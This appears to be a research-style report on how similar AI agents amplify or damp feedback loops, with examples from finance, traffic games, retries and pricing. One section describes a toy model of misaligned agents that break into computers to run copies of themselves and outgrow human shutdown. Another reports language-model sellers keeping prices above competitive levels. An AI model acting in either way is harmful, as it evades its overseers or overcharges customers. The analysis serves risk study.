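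Shared errors can also be much worse for an individual than for firms. Suppose a woman who would repay a loan applies to five banks, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, all five reject her in one case in 100,000, but if they all use the same model, this happens in one case in ten.

Training a separate version of the model for each bank might not prevent shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two causes. If a mistake comes from randomness in training, another version trained on the same data may get the answer right. If the data contain nobody like a particular applicant, every version may reject her, and the banks need new data.

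### Two theories of how similarity causes crashes

Agents can be alike in ways their forecasts don't reveal. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, describe agents that forecast in two steps. An agent first turns market data into features, such as a measure of how nervous buyers are, and then gives each feature a weight. Two agents with the same features but different weights may disagree on most days, yet both will miss anything important that their features leave out.

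Qiu and Han expect such agents to disagree in calm markets and then act together under stress. Calm prices would make the market look safe and encourage the agents to build large positions, which they would all have to cut when a shock came. They also expect the danger to begin before the agents' features become identical.

The paper's mathematics only partly supports this. It sets an upper limit on the difference between two agents' forecasts, based on how much their features and weights differ. Similar features lower this limit, but agents with very different weights can still disagree, including in a crisis. The paper proposes a good test, which compares two groups of agents whose forecasts differ equally in normal times, one group with similar features and the other with varied features. It reports no results from this test, although its policy section refers to findings.

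Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, add a feedback loop. In their model, AI traders receive signals with a common error, and the resulting price changes affect the value of the asset itself. For example, a company whose share price falls may have to pay more to borrow, which makes it worth less. The strength of the loop is

*r* = (share of AI traders × correlation of their signals × effect of price on value)/price impact,

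where price impact is how far an order moves the price. Each round of the loop adds *r* times the previous round's effect, so the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen estimate that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. If price changes had no effect on value, *r* would be zero. Correlated signals would then still make prices more volatile, but this loop would not amplify losses.

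The claim that risk accelerates as AI spreads depends on a doubtful step. In the model, price impact falls as more traders use AI, and *r* grows faster because its formula divides by price impact. Meng and Chen describe this fall as a loss of market depth, the market's ability to absorb orders. But a low price impact normally means that a market is deep, and orders that move the price less should weaken a feedback loop.

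The losses are also model estimates, not measurements of real crashes. In a separate simulation, the largest price fall grew from 14 to 40 per cent as the share of AI traders rose from 10 to 90 per cent and the correlation between their signals rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

Meng and Chen did observe that large American investment managers' portfolios became more alike. On a scale where 0 means no holdings in common and 1 means identical proportions, their average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022. It reached 0.131 during the Covid crisis in 2020. The comparison ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT was launched, so it provides almost no evidence about language-model agents.

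The study also doesn't clearly show that earlier forms of AI caused the change. As part of their test for causation, Meng and Chen judged how receptive a manager was to technology by how much of its early portfolio was in the 50 most widely held investments. But the portfolios of managers that already held popular shares would also have become more alike if those companies grew faster than others. The analysis adjusts for holdings in the largest companies, but this may not rule out that explanation.

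Interruptions to ChatGPT offer more direct evidence from real markets. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in 2025 that when the service was unavailable, trading volume dropped markedly, especially in companies with recent news, and prices varied less during the day. Many investors were evidently relying on ChatGPT, but the lower volume doesn't show that it had been leading them to trade in the same direction. The researchers attribute the steadier prices to a drop in informed trading, and found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

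## What happens when each agent does best by avoiding the crowd?

An investor who expects a run on a fund does best to join it, but a driver who expects a traffic jam does best to take another road. Choices of road are strategic substitutes, so congestion should correct itself as drivers leave the crowded road for the faster, empty one. But this works only if some drivers move and others stay, and drivers who all reason the same way will all move or all stay.

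### The El Farol bar

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If they all expect 30 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 90, nobody does.

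In Arthur's simulations, each person had a different handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but it averaged 60. When too many people used rules that predicted a full bar, few came. That made the rules that predicted a quiet bar accurate, so people returned.

Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. Everyone would have seen the same attendance figures, so they would all pick the same rule, and the bar would be either full or empty every week.

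*Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) shows that even simple automata can organise themselves so that attendance settles near the comfortable level of 60. It uses the minority game, which Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997 as a simpler version of the problem. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides at the same time, and those on the smaller side win.

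### Two roads and four messages

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) puts language models in a game of this kind. Every morning, fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini each commute by one of two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all take the same one.

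If a share *p* of the drivers takes one road, the average trip takes

*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes.

An even split of drivers gives the best possible average, 60 minutes. If each driver tossed a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes, because the split would rarely be exactly even.

The copies knew the rules and their own roads and travel times on the last five days. The prompt also asked them to consider how the other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues then varied the daily traffic message, with ten runs of 60 days for each version:

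| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) | Drivers who changed roads each day | Drivers who took the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 | 7% | 4% |

The first and last rows are almost equally bad, but for opposite reasons.

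With no message, the drivers switched roads together. In one run, 29 of them were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the others stayed, so the next split was 2 to 48. The first road had gone from 4 drivers above an even split to 23 below it, a loop gain of almost −6. The swings then stopped growing only because there were no more drivers to move. From then on, nearly all the drivers changed roads every morning and crowded the other one.

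With the warning, the drivers stayed on the crowded road. If 47 drivers are on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and would arrive in 26.4 minutes, saving more than an hour, but hardly anyone switched. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowd never dispersed.

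The warning could also create a crowd. In some runs, Ezaki and colleagues introduced it on day 31, after a month of messages that gave only travel times. In one of these runs, the drivers had split 26 to 24 the day before. All 24 drivers on the emptier road then switched to the other, making the split 50 to 0. The gain here was positive and very large, even though drivers do better by leaving the crowd.

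These drivers seem to have responded to what they predicted others would do rather than to the traffic itself. Each expected the others to rush to the empty road, so each avoided it, and the rush never happened. Their own slow trips did not change this behaviour. In a version with 20 drivers, they switched roads after about 3 per cent of slow trips but after almost every fast one, so the few who found the empty road went straight back to the jam. In a sample of the copies' written reasons, 89 per cent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though such explanations may not show what caused the choice.

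Giving drivers more information shortened trips in one case and lengthened them in another. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding them to the tip alone raised it from 64 to 80, because 82 per cent of drivers now followed the tip. When travel times replaced the warning on day 31, almost everyone switched to the empty road at once, and trips that day took 94 to 100 minutes. They settled at around 70 over the following days.

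### Why it helped to warn some of the drivers

Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups in which some drivers received the tip with the warning and the rest received the previous day's travel times. Trips were shortest on average when only a minority were warned, taking 63.5 minutes with 12 of the 50 drivers warned, compared with 71 when nobody was warned and 95 when everybody was.

The two groups err in opposite directions. Among drivers who see only travel times, 69.5 per cent take the road that was emptier the day before, which is too many. Among warned drivers, only 3.8 per cent do. If a share *x* receives the warning and each group goes on behaving as it did alone, half of all drivers will take the emptier road when

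0.695(1 − *x*) + 0.038*x* = 0.5,

which gives *x* = 0.30. The warned share has to be small because warned drivers are much further from 50 per cent than the others are.

The calculation is about right on the best share of drivers to warn, but it underestimates the average time. With 12 warned drivers it predicts 60.2 minutes, about 3 minutes less than the real figure, partly because it ignores day-to-day changes. To use the method, a traffic planner also has to know how the model responds to each message, and measure this again whenever the model changes. Sending everyone the bare tip worked about as well, with an average of 64 minutes.

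### Other models and more reasoning

The size of the warning's effect depended heavily on the model and on how much it reasoned before answering. These are averages over five runs, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier figures:

| Model | Average trip with the tip (minutes) | Average trip with the tip and warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
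| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 | 90 |

Drivers tossing coins would have beaten every entry in this table.

Only the models in the first and last rows locked onto one road by Ezaki and colleagues' definition. Three of the five Claude runs with the warning came very close, with about 21 per cent of drivers switching each day against a limit of 20 per cent.

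Reasoning reduced the damage from the warning in GPT-5.4 mini but made outcomes worse in GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. At its default setting, Luna avoided the emptier road even when the message contained no warning, and 88 per cent of the reasons it gave in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. Every copy had apparently inferred that others would follow the tip.

Two other papers also give reason to doubt that more capable agents share a limited resource better. According to *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that larger models overloaded an El Farol-type resource more often, in groups of only three or four agents. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) argues that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on the capacity per agent.

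The two-road game is also simpler than real traffic, where roads differ in length and width, giving drivers other reasons to choose between them. Every prompt also included an instruction to think about how others would react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing that caused the jam.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play the game in 12 groups of 20, for 40 days each. Players earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times, and the other six saw the tip and the warning. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in the first six groups and 61.8 in the others, about what groups of this size would get by tossing coins. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini copies, trips averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's travel times and 96 with the tip and the warning.

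People stayed near an even split, taking the emptier road 51 per cent of the time on average with either message, although few individuals divided their choices evenly. Some usually took the emptier road and others usually avoided it, and they kept these habits throughout the game. Of 100 copies that received the warning, 98 took the emptier road on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with only 11 of 120 people. The comparison is imperfect because the people's instructions did not ask them to anticipate others' reactions. Still, their varied habits are a plausible reason for the balance, as the different forecasting rules are in Arthur's bar.

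Another 240 people then shared the roads with copies of GPT-5.4 mini, in 24 groups of 20. Everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

| AI drivers out of 20 | Average trip, whole group | People's average trip | AI drivers' average trip | People who took the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 | 83% |
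| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 | 91% |

The AI drivers kept avoiding the emptier road, and the people learned to take it. In the groups with 15 AI drivers, the share of people on that road rose from 62 per cent in the first few days to 95 per cent in the last ten. They did this without knowing what share of the players were AI. When asked afterwards, they guessed 63, 67 and 69 per cent on average, but the true figures were 25, 50 and 75.

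Each person could offset only one AI driver, so ten people could balance ten AI drivers almost completely, but five could not balance 15. If all 15 AI drivers take one road and all five people take the other, their trips last 80 and 40 minutes respectively, an average of 70 minutes per driver. The real groups' average was within about a minute of that, so the people had done nearly all they could to help the group.

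The average of 71 minutes was better than the 96 minutes of an all-AI group, but all the remaining delay fell on the AI drivers, whose trips were 20 minutes longer than an even split would have given them. If each had been driving for a client, people who delegated the choice would have lost time, and those who chose for themselves would have gained.

These groups may have differed in more than their number of AI drivers, because Ezaki and colleagues filled the groups that needed the most people first. Still, in all eight sets of three groups, traffic was less balanced with 15 AI drivers than with 5.

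### A stronger model among weaker ones

Ezaki and colleagues didn't test different AI models together, so their experiment can't show whether a variety of models would spread the traffic. Chong and colleagues mixed two models in the minority game, though both were from Google. Some of the eleven players ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each of 100 rounds, every player chose one of two sides, gaining a point for being in the minority and losing one for being in the majority.

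A single Pro player beat its Flash-Lite opponents by 0.11 points per round. Two or three Pro players had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite players by 0.33 points per round. Six players are a majority of the 11, so they all lose whenever they all make the same choice. They did not always do so, but their choices were correlated at about 0.25, while the Flash-Lite players' choices were almost unrelated.

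Under Chong and colleagues' theory, the Pro players' advantage should disappear when the two groups' opposing pulls balance. Given the recent results, the Flash-Lite players choose one side about 54 per cent of the time, an average pull of 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 per player. If the Pro players detect this and choose the opposite side 74 per cent of the time, their average pull is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 per player. The two groups then balance when Pro players make up about 14 per cent of the total, or one or two players out of 11. Above that share, the side the Pro players favour becomes the crowded one.

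The experiment is small, with one to three runs per mixture, and the lone player's advantage could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether Pro was anticipating its opponents' choices. Six players who shared any rule, even one that ignored the others, would have lost in much the same way because of their similarity. When each model played only against copies of itself, Pro lost 0.40 points per round and Flash-Lite lost 0.26, compared with about 0.25 for players who toss coins.

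### Can copies differ when they are rewarded for it?

In none of these games did the instructions tell agents outright to choose differently from one another. Ballestero and colleagues did so in one version of their experiment with open questions such as naming a city. The table shows how often two respondents gave the same answer:

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
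|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Give the same answer as the other | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Give a different answer from the other | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive, and they were far better than people at matching. When a task rewarded difference, pairing two different models removed most of the disadvantage that copies of the same model had.

The qualities that help agents match make it harder for them to differ. Two identical programs that use no randomness and receive the same prompt will always match, so they will always succeed at the second task and fail at the third. Randomness makes the third task easy. Two players who each pick a letter of the alphabet at random will choose the same one only once in 26 tries on average, and neither needs to know anything about the other.

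The models' written reasoning shows that they usually understood what the third task required, and most of it was about finding an obscure answer. But two copies that both avoid the obvious city by looking for an obscure one can easily pick the same obscure city. Telling the models they faced an exact copy of themselves reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points.

Ballestero and colleagues got better results with a more mechanical procedure, in which they asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12 per cent, from 26 per cent for the same models in the ordinary task. The copies could therefore differ more than they did in the ordinary task, but they did not use this procedure unprompted.

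Giving each copy a different prompt is another way to separate them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with nine agents, each with one job to finish and one round left to do it. One server could process six jobs and the other could process two. All nine saw a record showing that the larger server was working again after an outage.

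The record was correct, and almost every copy of four models followed it and chose the larger server. That server finished six jobs while the smaller one stood idle. Copies of a fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished about five jobs. The two servers could have finished eight, and agents that each independently had a 74 per cent chance of choosing the larger server would have finished 7.4 on average.

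The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without explaining what it was for. When each agent in a group had a different number, copies of GPT-6.1 Sol and of Gemini finished 7.25 jobs on average. Sol's copies chose the smaller server only when their number was 0.7 or higher, so giving them different numbers split them between the servers. When all nine had the same number, Sol's copies finished only 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number, because whole groups sometimes chose the smaller server.

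The private random numbers made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, whose copies kept choosing the larger server. Chong and colleagues also gave private random numbers to their minority-game players, but the players rarely followed them, and the stronger model did not regain its advantage.

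## Which deployments outside finance correct themselves and which run away?

Anyone who thinks a share is too expensive can try to profit by selling it, which helps bring the price down. Many systems outside finance also have feedback loops, but often nobody in them has this incentive. The loop gain still applies to these systems. It is the ratio of a small change's size after one trip around the loop to its size at the start.

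### Two sellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out the cause by watching the page, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

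Together, the two rules multiplied prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268 per round, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Eight rounds took bordeebook's price from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), and cut its price to $106.23. In response, bordeebook's price fell to $134.97.

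Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed a margin.

The gain would have been below one only if bordeebook had charged less than 0.2 per cent more than profnath, or profnath had charged at least 21.3 per cent less than bordeebook. Even then the prices would have fallen towards zero, because each rule depended only on the other seller's price and not on any fixed amount. If bordeebook had averaged its usual figure with a fixed $100, the gain would have been 0.63 and its price would have settled at about $137. A maximum price would also have stopped the rise, but Eisen points out that neither program had such a check.

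This evidence comes from a single incident. Eisen inferred the pricing rules from public prices, but the rules matched every price change for a week. The comparison with a share market fails because these prices rose without any sales, so buyers who refused to pay millions of dollars had no effect on them.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices ended up above the competitive level, which is the level at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. With one prompt, profits came close to those of a monopoly.

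Their data allow a rough estimate of the gain. With that prompt, a seller's next price was 0.484 higher for each unit its own last price was above its usual level, and 0.103 higher for each unit its rival's was. If both prices are one unit above their usual levels, both will be about 0.59 units above them in the next round, a gain of about 0.59. The gain is 0.30 with a prompt that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting. With both prompts, price rises and price cuts therefore fade, and prices return towards a level that is already too high for customers. These estimates are averages, and they explain only about a fifth of the price variation with the first prompt and less with the second.

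Some combinations of models do not settle. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a similar market for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four companies and allowing as little reasoning as possible. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Runs that settled, out of 20 | Average price in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
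| Four Gemini | 19 | 2.29 |
| Four Claude | 19 | 1.91 |
| Four DeepSeek | 14 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | 0 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 20 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 5 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers' written plans contained only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices, with no profit calculation. If all four prices rise by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same, so this rule gives no seller a reason to lower its price again. The gain for a shared change is therefore exactly one, and prices wander. In 14 of the 20 runs they drifted well above the monopoly price, and in two they fell below cost. Only 6 of the 60 runs that paired two GPT sellers with another model settled, so two were usually enough to keep prices moving.

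Mixing models did not reliably lower prices either. The market with one seller of each kind was close to competitive on average, but Gemini and Claude together earned nearly the full monopoly profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found that pairing a large model with a small one can keep prices high, because the small one follows the large one's lead.

A language model can also form a feedback loop with a much simpler program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From round 3 the model matched the rule's price. Customers then split equally between the two sellers, so the rule made a sale and raised its price, and the model followed. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and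 stayed there. This was a single run, but every step is easy to explain.

Bichler and colleagues also varied the information the models received. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), pairs of models stayed near 1 when given the full history of both sellers' prices. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the history with a summary roughly halved the figure. It fell to 0.13 when the researchers made both changes, had the models assign probabilities to a range of prices, and let them revise these only every 50 rounds. Hiding the rival's price does not always help. In another run, a model without that information learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

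All of this evidence about language models comes from simulations. For older pricing software, Lee cites measurements from German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted the software, but not when only one did.

Unlike share traders, sellers all gain when prices are too high. A single seller can still profit from undercutting the others. In Lee's market, cutting its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would raise a seller's profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. But the prospect of retaliation can outweigh this incentive. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, it charged slightly more. Customers would gain most from a correction, but all they can do is buy less.

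### Retries that overload a server

Software usually retries a request when an online service doesn't answer in time. This works well for brief faults, but each retry gives an overloaded server more to do. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) explains that engineers call a failure metastable if it continues after its original cause has gone.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Clients resend a request after every four steps without an answer. The server recovered after one temporary surge, but after another the backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step.

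By a rough calculation, a backlog of 100 requests means a wait of about three steps, which is too short to trigger retries. The server can handle 5 extra requests per step, so it clears the backlog in 20 steps. A backlog of 150 means a wait of more than four steps, so clients send every new request at least twice. The server then receives 60 requests per step, spends much of its capacity answering duplicates, and falls behind by another 25 requests each step.

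So the gain rises from below one to above one as the backlog grows, which makes the danger easy to miss in everyday operation. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, warns that retries can lower a service's daily error rate while making a small outage more likely to turn into a large one. Brooker (2021) calls such episodes retry storms.

Retries also multiply when services call each other. tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026) describes a case where nearly every request fails and each caller retries twice. One request to the first service becomes three, and if that service calls a second one, the second receives nine. A language-model agent that repeats a failed tool call would add another layer of retries.

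*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), examines metastable failures described in public incident reports from large and small organisations. In a presentation of the work, Huang (2022) said that they had found 21 cases in more than 600 reports, and that the outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. Metastable failures accounted for four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade. Retries were the most common reason that the failures continued, and played this role in more than half of the cases, according to a passage quoted by the blogger ziyueqiu in *MetastableFailure (OSDI 22) 论文阅读*. Organisations choose which incidents to publish, so these figures don't show how common the problem is overall. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by cloud engineers, describes it as rare and credits ordinary safeguards with preventing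 or limiting the vast majority of failures.

One safeguard is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. Longer waits reduce the number of retries per second, which lowers the gain. But AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that retries may still arrive in clusters, because clients that failed together may wait for the same time. Suppose 1,000 clients fail at once and the server can handle 200 requests per second. If they all wait exactly four seconds, the server receives 1,000 requests at once. Random waits of up to ten seconds would spread the requests out to about 100 per second, which the server can handle.

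Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that exponential backoff eliminates the failure in their example, but according to the tianpan.co article, even well-randomised backoff only postpones the extra load during a long outage. One reason could be that new requests keep arriving, and each starts with a short wait. A limit on the total number of retries is more reliable. In the simulated service, if retries could never exceed 10 per cent of new requests, the load would be at most 33 and the backlog would shrink. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer new requests before retries. It can then answer all 30 new requests immediately, so they never need repeating.

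Unlike a share, an online service has an agreed right outcome: every request gets one prompt answer. But a client has little reason to retry less while others keep retrying. The company that runs the service gains from ending the overload, and can often end it without the clients' cooperation by changing how its server handles retries.

### Electricity use that moves together

Electricity suppliers sometimes lower their prices at night to reduce evening demand. If many devices respond automatically to the same price, they can create a new peak. Suppose a district uses 80 megawatts at 7 p.m. and 50 at midnight, not counting its 10,000 electric cars, which each draw 7 kilowatts while charging. Without a cheap rate, owners plug in at different times, and perhaps 4,000 cars are charging at 7 p.m., which brings demand to 108 megawatts. With a cheap rate from midnight, all 10,000 cars start charging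 then, and the peak moves to midnight and rises to 120 megawatts.

If a third of the cars started charging at midnight, a third at 2 a.m. and a third at 4 a.m., and each took two hours, they would add only about 23 megawatts at a time. But no owner gains anything by waiting until 2 a.m. if the price is the same as at midnight. With fixed prices there is also no feedback loop, because the midnight rush doesn't change the price that all the cars are responding to. The rush therefore returns every night at the same size.

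A price that follows demand rewards people for avoiding the rush, but it also creates a loop. Suppose evening demand would be 30 megawatts above night demand if devices ignored prices. Each megawatt of difference today makes tomorrow's evening price 0.1 pence higher than the night price. For each penny of price difference, devices move 4 megawatts from evening to night, which narrows the gap between the two by 8. The rule for the next day is then

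difference tomorrow = 30 − 0.8 × difference today.

The gain is −0.8, so the difference swings from day to day but settles at about 17 megawatts, a little over half its original size. With twice as many devices, the gain is −1.6. Starting from 30 megawatts, the difference goes to −18 and then to 59, and the swings grow until there are no more devices to move. This resembles the drivers who all changed roads every morning, and here too a successful trial with a few devices would not show what happens with many.

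These figures are calculated from made-up numbers. The German generators that had to switch off at 50.2 hertz are a documented case of a similar design problem, although they responded to frequency instead of price. The evidence that they were dangerous is a calculation of what would happen, not a blackout.

Electricity also lacks the kind of fundamental value that a share has. The right price at midnight depends on how many devices run then, so a device can't work it out without knowing what the others will do. But when prices follow demand, owners have an incentive to spread demand out, because each saves money by avoiding the hours that others choose.

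### Populations of agents that add more agents

In the other settings, the number of agents stays the same while they respond to a signal. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a case in which the number grows. Misaligned agents break into computers and use them to run more agents, which makes them better at breaking into other computers. Nobody has observed such runaway growth, and Crawley and Tanaka call their mathematical model a toy theory that is not meant to make precise predictions.

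In each round, the agents try to gain access to more computing power, and succeed with probability *p*. A success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the agents disappear, for example because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. On average, each round therefore multiplies the population by

1 + κ*p* − μ.

This is the loop gain. The population grows if *p* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if *p* is smaller. When agents work independently, *p* depends only on how capable each one is, so a population of a thousand agents grows or shrinks at the same rate as a population of ten.

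Collaboration changes this, because a larger group can search for weaknesses in more places and share what it finds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls as the group grows:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β).

Here *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs 20 per cent to grow, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then

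16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents.

To see what happens on either side of it, suppose that a success adds one agent for every two existing ones (κ = 0.5) and that a tenth of the agents disappear each round (μ = 0.1):

| Agents | Chance of success | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.98 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.04 |

A group of 10,000 agents would multiply where a group of 16 equally capable agents would die out. A developer who tested only the small group would see nothing alarming. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for multiple agents on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

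The threshold is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much the agents reasoned. In the example, these values give thresholds of about 1,780 and 88. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not measure whether agents could add more agents. The model therefore explains how a threshold could arise, but it can't yet be used to predict where one would be.

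Other assumptions about collaboration change the result more. If communication limits how much useful work a group can do, there may be no threshold, and populations of every size shrink. If agents in very large groups get in each other's way, growth can stop. In one version, populations of between about 761 and 2,610 agents grow, while smaller and larger ones shrink, so a growing population would settle near 2,610. The main model also assumes that computing power never runs short and that large groups lose the same fraction of agents as small ones. If large groups are easier to detect, a group would lose a larger fraction of its agents as it grew.

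Nothing in the main model pulls the population towards a particular size, so there is no equivalent of fundamental value here. The agents also have no reason to correct the growth if more agents help them reach their goals. The correction has to come from people outside the population, who must find agents and shut them down faster than the agents can add new ones.

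## What turns amplification into damping?

Exchanges, regulators and companies that deploy many agents can try to change any part of the feedback loop. They can make each agent respond less, have fewer agents act at the same moment, reduce the mistakes that agents share, or stop the agents altogether. Each remedy helps against some kinds of instability and can make others worse.

### Smaller responses

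In the earlier examples, each trader bought or sold one share for every unit by which the price was wrong, and each share moved the price by 0.005. If all the traders halve their response, the loop gain changes as follows:

| Traders | Without them, the deviation would | Gain | Gain with halved responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 who buy when the price is too high | vanish | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 440 who sell when the price is too high | persist | −1.2 | −0.1 |
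| 100 who sell when the price is too high | persist | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 40 who buy when the price is too high | persist | 1.2 | 1.1 |

In the first two rows, the deviation shrinks instead of growing. In the third, the traders were already correcting the price, and halving their response only slows the correction. In the last row, the deviation still grows, though more slowly. Even removing those 40 traders would only bring the gain down to one, so someone has to trade in the opposite direction to bring the price back.

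A position limit restricts how much each trader can hold. Suppose each of the 240 traders in the first row can buy at most 20 extra shares. A small rise still grows by 20 per cent per round, but the traders can't push the price up by more than 240 × 20 × 0.005 = 24. The price stops at 84 and stays there, because the limit doesn't bring it back to 60.

Some limits force funds to sell. If a fund may hold at most eight times its own capital, a loss forces it to sell, as happened to quantitative funds in August 2007. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes a similar risk in government bonds, where many hedge funds follow similar strategies with borrowed money. Market intelligence suggests that hedge funds cutting these positions helped push up French bond yields. A limit that only stops a fund from adding to its position would avoid forced sales but leave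 the fund's lenders exposed to larger losses.

A rate limit should depend on something the agents can't inflate. The limit on the program that sold index futures in May 2010 failed because it rose with trading volume, which high-frequency traders were inflating. Capping retries at 10 per cent of new requests works better because retries don't add to the number of new requests.

Traders who know an asset's value can also respond too weakly. Slides published by the ECB describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which algorithms learned by trial and error to trade less aggressively against each other. Their profits rose above the competitive level, while the market became less liquid and prices less informative. With little random trading, the algorithms used price movements as a signal to stop holding back. With a lot of it, they held back because of a bias in how they learned, labelled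 "artificial stupidity" in the slides.

### Acting at different times

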